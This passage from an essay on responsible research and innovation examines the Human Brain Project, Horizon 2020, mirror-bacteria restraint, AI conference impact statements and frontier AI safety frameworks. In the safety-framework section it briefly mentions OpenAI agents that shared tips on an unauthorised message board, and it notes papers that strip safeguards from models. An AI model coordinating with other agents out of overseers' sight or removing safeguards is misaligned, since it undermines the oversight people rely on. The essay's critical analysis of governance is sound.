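The European Union tried RRI on a much larger scale in the Human Brain Project, which used powerful computers to study the brain from 2013 to 2023. The project involved more than 500 researchers and cost €607 million. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* includes partners' contributions in that figure, whereas Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, describe all of it as EU funding. Salles, Bjaalie and colleagues, in *The Human Brain Project*, report that work on ethics and society took about 4.5 percent of the budget. If that share applied to the core budget of a little over €400 million, this work received about €18 million.

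The money paid for social scientists and philosophers to work alongside the neuroscientists, and each part of the project had someone responsible for reporting ethical concerns. Organisers consulted more than 3,300 members of the public in the first seven years. The Foresight Lab at King's College London wrote science-fiction scenarios with researchers to explore how armies, police forces and intelligence agencies might use their work. *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project*, by the project's ethics researchers Aicardi, Fothergill and colleagues, discusses how a project that might contribute to general AI should manage the existential risk.

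Some of this work had lasting effects. The scenarios helped lead to a working group on military and other worrying uses of the research, and another of the lab's discussions led to a brain-modelling team joining the project. But Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab 2013-2020*, concede that raising awareness was easier than influencing what the project studied. They conclude that people who do this work need an accepted role with a project's governing bodies. Some of the project's scientists questioned whether the ethics team had any mandate to make recommendations.

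The biggest change of direction came from elsewhere. In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management, and threatening to boycott it. After mediation, the project replaced its leadership structure. The project could ignore a scenario and carry on, but it needed neuroscientists, so the protest succeeded.

Outside experts who assessed the project in 2024 counted more than 3,000 publications, 92 patent filings and 12 new companies. Their executive summary does not mention RRI. *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy* (Stahl and Bitsch, 2023) reports that the EU's call for proposals to develop EBRAINS, the project's successor, did not mention RRI either, which left little money to continue the RRI work. Stahl and Bitsch helped produce a toolkit for future researchers, but expected it to have little effect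 unless institutions gave people the time and a reason to use it.

It's hard to say whether the €18 million was well spent. If a conversation about military uses persuaded a scientist not to publish something dangerous, there may be no record of it. That possibility is a reason not to call the work a failure, but it doesn't show that the work succeeded. The working group is better evidence of success, since it gave people a continuing job to do.

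### Horizon 2020

The Human Brain Project received much of its money from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. The programme had a budget of nearly €80 billion and funded more than 35,000 projects, according to the European Commission's *Horizon 2020 (2014-2020)*. The Commission declared RRI a priority throughout the programme, and by 2020 it had spent €1.88 billion, a little over 2 percent of the budget, on more than 1,100 projects related to some aspect of RRI.

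In *Improve alignment of research policy and societal values*, Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues examined how much of this priority reached researchers. They read the programme's official documents, interviewed 257 people and used software to search the stated aims of 13,644 projects for words connected with the six themes. RRI was prominent in strategy statements, weaker in calls for proposals, and largely absent from the criteria assessors used to select projects for funding. They concluded that people had mostly referred to RRI without understanding it, or as an "empty signifier". They also cite a survey of more than 3,100 funded researchers, the vast majority of whom were unfamiliar with RRI.

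Counting words is a crude way to measure responsibility, because a careful virologist may never write "public engagement" and a careless one can copy it from the instructions. Novitzky and colleagues warn against inferring that researchers who haven't heard of RRI are irresponsible. But their finding about the selection criteria doesn't depend on counting words in project descriptions. Scientists competing for a grant have little reason to write a page about something that doesn't count towards their score.

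Interviews suggest that many scientists reasoned this way. In *Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020*, Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues (2022) used 112 interviews to study eight of the programme's 19 parts. Most of the eight had no meaningful or systematic RRI. The European Research Council had €13 billion and chose projects only for scientific excellence. One interviewee in that part saw RRI as a burden that took up space applicants could use to show how good their science was. Others thought basic researchers owed society no such duty, a view close to Bridgman's in 1947.

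In another part of the programme, which supports researchers' careers, applicants had to fill in a table about ethics, but assessors were told to ignore ethical issues because a separate board dealt with them. Interviewees said applicants treated the table as boxes to fill. The programme's "public engagement" mostly meant scientists telling the public about their work, without letting anyone influence it.

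Both studies come from the same EU-funded project and share several authors, so they do not independently confirm each other. But they were written by people who want RRI to succeed, which makes their criticism more credible.

Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021 to 2027, kept some mentions of RRI but dropped the separate funding line that had supported it. The parts of RRI that lasted best are those the Commission made conditions of funding. Universities and public bodies now need a gender equality plan to be eligible for most grants, and grant holders must make their publications freely available. No comparable general rule requires applicants to show that they changed a project after asking what harm it might do.

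### Synthetic biology and mirror bacteria

Synthetic biologists redesign living things, or try to build them from simpler parts. Before British funders invested heavily in the field, two of them, including EPSRC, organised a public dialogue. In 2010 about 160 people attended workshops around the country. They broadly supported the field, on certain conditions, and wanted to ask scientists why they were doing the research, what they hoped to gain, what else it might do and how they knew they were right. The government's 2012 plan for the field made RRI one of its five themes, and the research centres that followed employed social scientists.

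This cost little compared with the research, and it changed how funders and scientists talked about the field. There is less evidence that it changed what scientists built. *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework* notes that few researchers have studied whether training in responsible innovation changes how people design things.

The field's clearest act of restraint began with scientists. In December 2024, 38 of them, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, as some biologists had hoped to do. Many molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so it might spread through people, animals and plants almost unopposed. Viruses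 that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. The group published a technical report of about 300 pages to support its case.

One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell but stopped after studying the risks. The group asked other scientists not to create mirror organisms, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless there was compelling evidence that they would be safe. It did not want to stop research on individual mirror-image molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as long-lasting medicines.

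Since then, scientists have discussed the warning at conferences in Paris, Manchester and elsewhere, and a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Scientists widely agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, but they agree much less about which earlier steps are too dangerous. One such step is a mirror-image version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins. It would help drug makers but would also be a step towards building a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued against restrictions that would hold back useful molecular work.

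These scientists met all four of Stilgoe's demands reasonably well, mostly without using the language of RRI. They looked for the danger at least a decade before anyone was likely to create it, questioned a goal that some of them had pursued, sought criticism from immunologists and ecologists, and stopped. The general public played little part in the original decision. That seems excusable, because scientists who decline to create a danger impose no risk on anyone, whereas those who want to go ahead have much more reason to consult the public first.

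Stopping also required giving up unusually little. Nobody was selling mirror bacteria, and most of the expected medical benefits could come from mirror molecules. Frontier AI developers would have to give up products that hundreds of millions of people use. The difference is partly due to timing, because Adamala asked the question before she had a mirror cell, investors or customers. An AI company can still do the same for a capability it has not yet built.

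### Impact statements at AI conferences

AI researchers tried a modest form of anticipation in 2020. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, required every paper to state its broader impact, including possible harm to society. The organisers also sent a few of the more than 9,000 submissions to ethics reviewers and rejected four on ethical grounds.

The statements probably made some researchers consider the uses of their work for the first time. However, researchers had to write them after finishing the research, when it was too late to choose a different project. Many also had little basis for predicting how their work would be used. Someone who has proved a theorem about how fast a training method converges can say only that it might make AI cheaper, which could do good or harm. The next year NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that included a question about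 negative impacts.

ICML, another leading conference, later introduced its own compulsory impact statement. Its template gave authors a ready-made statement that the work may have many consequences for society, but none that need highlighting. That is reasonable for a paper that proves a theorem, but an author who has found a way to strip the safeguards from a model can paste it in too, and only an attentive reviewer would object.

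At most, a conference can refuse to publish a paper. Frontier developers now announce many of their most important models on their own websites, so rejection would have little effect on them.

### Company safety frameworks and the four demands

A frontier developer could keep every promise in its safety framework and still fall well short of the four demands.

The frameworks do best on anticipation, because they name particular dangerous capabilities to test for. This is far more specific than anything Horizon 2020 required, but it covers only dangers the company has already thought of. No ordinary test of a single model would have revealed the behaviour of the OpenAI agents that shared tips on an unauthorised message board.

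Safety frameworks mostly lack reflexivity. EPSRC expects researchers to examine their motives for doing the work at all, whereas companies usually write safety frameworks on the assumption that they will build the next model, and use them to set out the precautions it needs. Executives and employees do discuss in public whether their companies should build these models, but a reflexive framework would have to let their doubts affect the company's decisions. For example, a company could require its board to decide before each large training run whether the argument that rivals would build the model anyway still holds, and to publish its reasons.

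The companies consult experts such as METR much more than the public, though they have sometimes asked ordinary people how a model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic invited about a thousand Americans to help write principles for a chatbot, and OpenAI paid ten teams to try out similar ideas. These efforts fall far short of collective consent, because none of the people consulted could decide whether the company should train a more dangerous model, and the farmer in Bolivia wasn't even asked how the chatbot should behave.

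The companies respond to what they learn, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run, but they have also responded to competition by loosening their commitments. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten want innovators to respond to public values and new knowledge about risk, so changing quickly isn't enough to meet their standard. The SPICE team had to convince a panel it hadn't chosen, and its funder could delay the flight, whereas a frontier developer mostly decides for itself whether it has passed review.

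### Whether the idea or its use is at fault

Critics of RRI complain that it is vague, and its supporters partly agree. Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues admit in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* that in reality it "lacks definition and clarity". After eight years, the Human Brain Project's own RRI team was still debating what the term meant. EPSRC replies that it is deliberately not prescriptive, because different research needs different treatment and a detailed review would sometimes be premature. That is a good reason to leave a mathematician alone, but it doesn't justify vague requirements for someone whose model may help to make a virus, because researchers have no reason to change what they do if they cannot fail the standard. The SPICE panel turned the same broad ideas into five criteria, and the project team did not meet all of them at first.

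There is also plenty of evidence that RRI becomes paperwork, including Horizon 2020's ethics table and ICML's ready-made sentence. Even in the Human Brain Project, legal requirements such as data protection tended to crowd out broader questions because they were obviously urgent. Defenders can fairly reply that paperwork sometimes works. Consent forms protect patients because an ethics board reads them and can refuse permission for a trial, but many RRI forms are never read by anyone with power over the research.

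Novitzky and colleagues blame the Commission's implementation. They point out that when such a policy fails, people tend to question its values when they should question how officials applied it. They call for assessors to consider RRI when choosing projects and for longer investment in teaching people what it means. Von Schomberg (2020), in *Responsible Innovation*, goes further and argues that universities and public research institutes must change radically.

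They may be right about Horizon 2020, where the Commission never really tested whether RRI works when funding depends on it. But this defence can't excuse every failure. Scientists resisted RRI partly because it conflicted with other things they and the Commission wanted, such as scientific excellence and economic growth, and a better form of RRI would not remove that conflict. Von Schomberg hopes that everyone will respond to everyone else, but that does not settle who decides when a promising project must wait or stop.

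This matters most for private companies, which RRI has hardly reached. UKRI's *Responsible innovation* recommends a guidance standard for businesses, PAS 440, but a company loses nothing by ignoring it. Some companies have accepted limits without a public funder. In 2009, several companies that make DNA to order agreed to check customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening costs them money and some business, but a buyer can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

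Public funders can't impose conditions on a frontier developer as EPSRC did on SPICE, because the developer doesn't need their grants. Investors and suppliers of computing power could set similar conditions, but they profit when the next model goes ahead. A legislature could require a review before a large training run, in which the company would have to answer the questions that the SPICE team faced about its test with 150 litres of water. The company would not choose the review panel, and the panel could delay the run.
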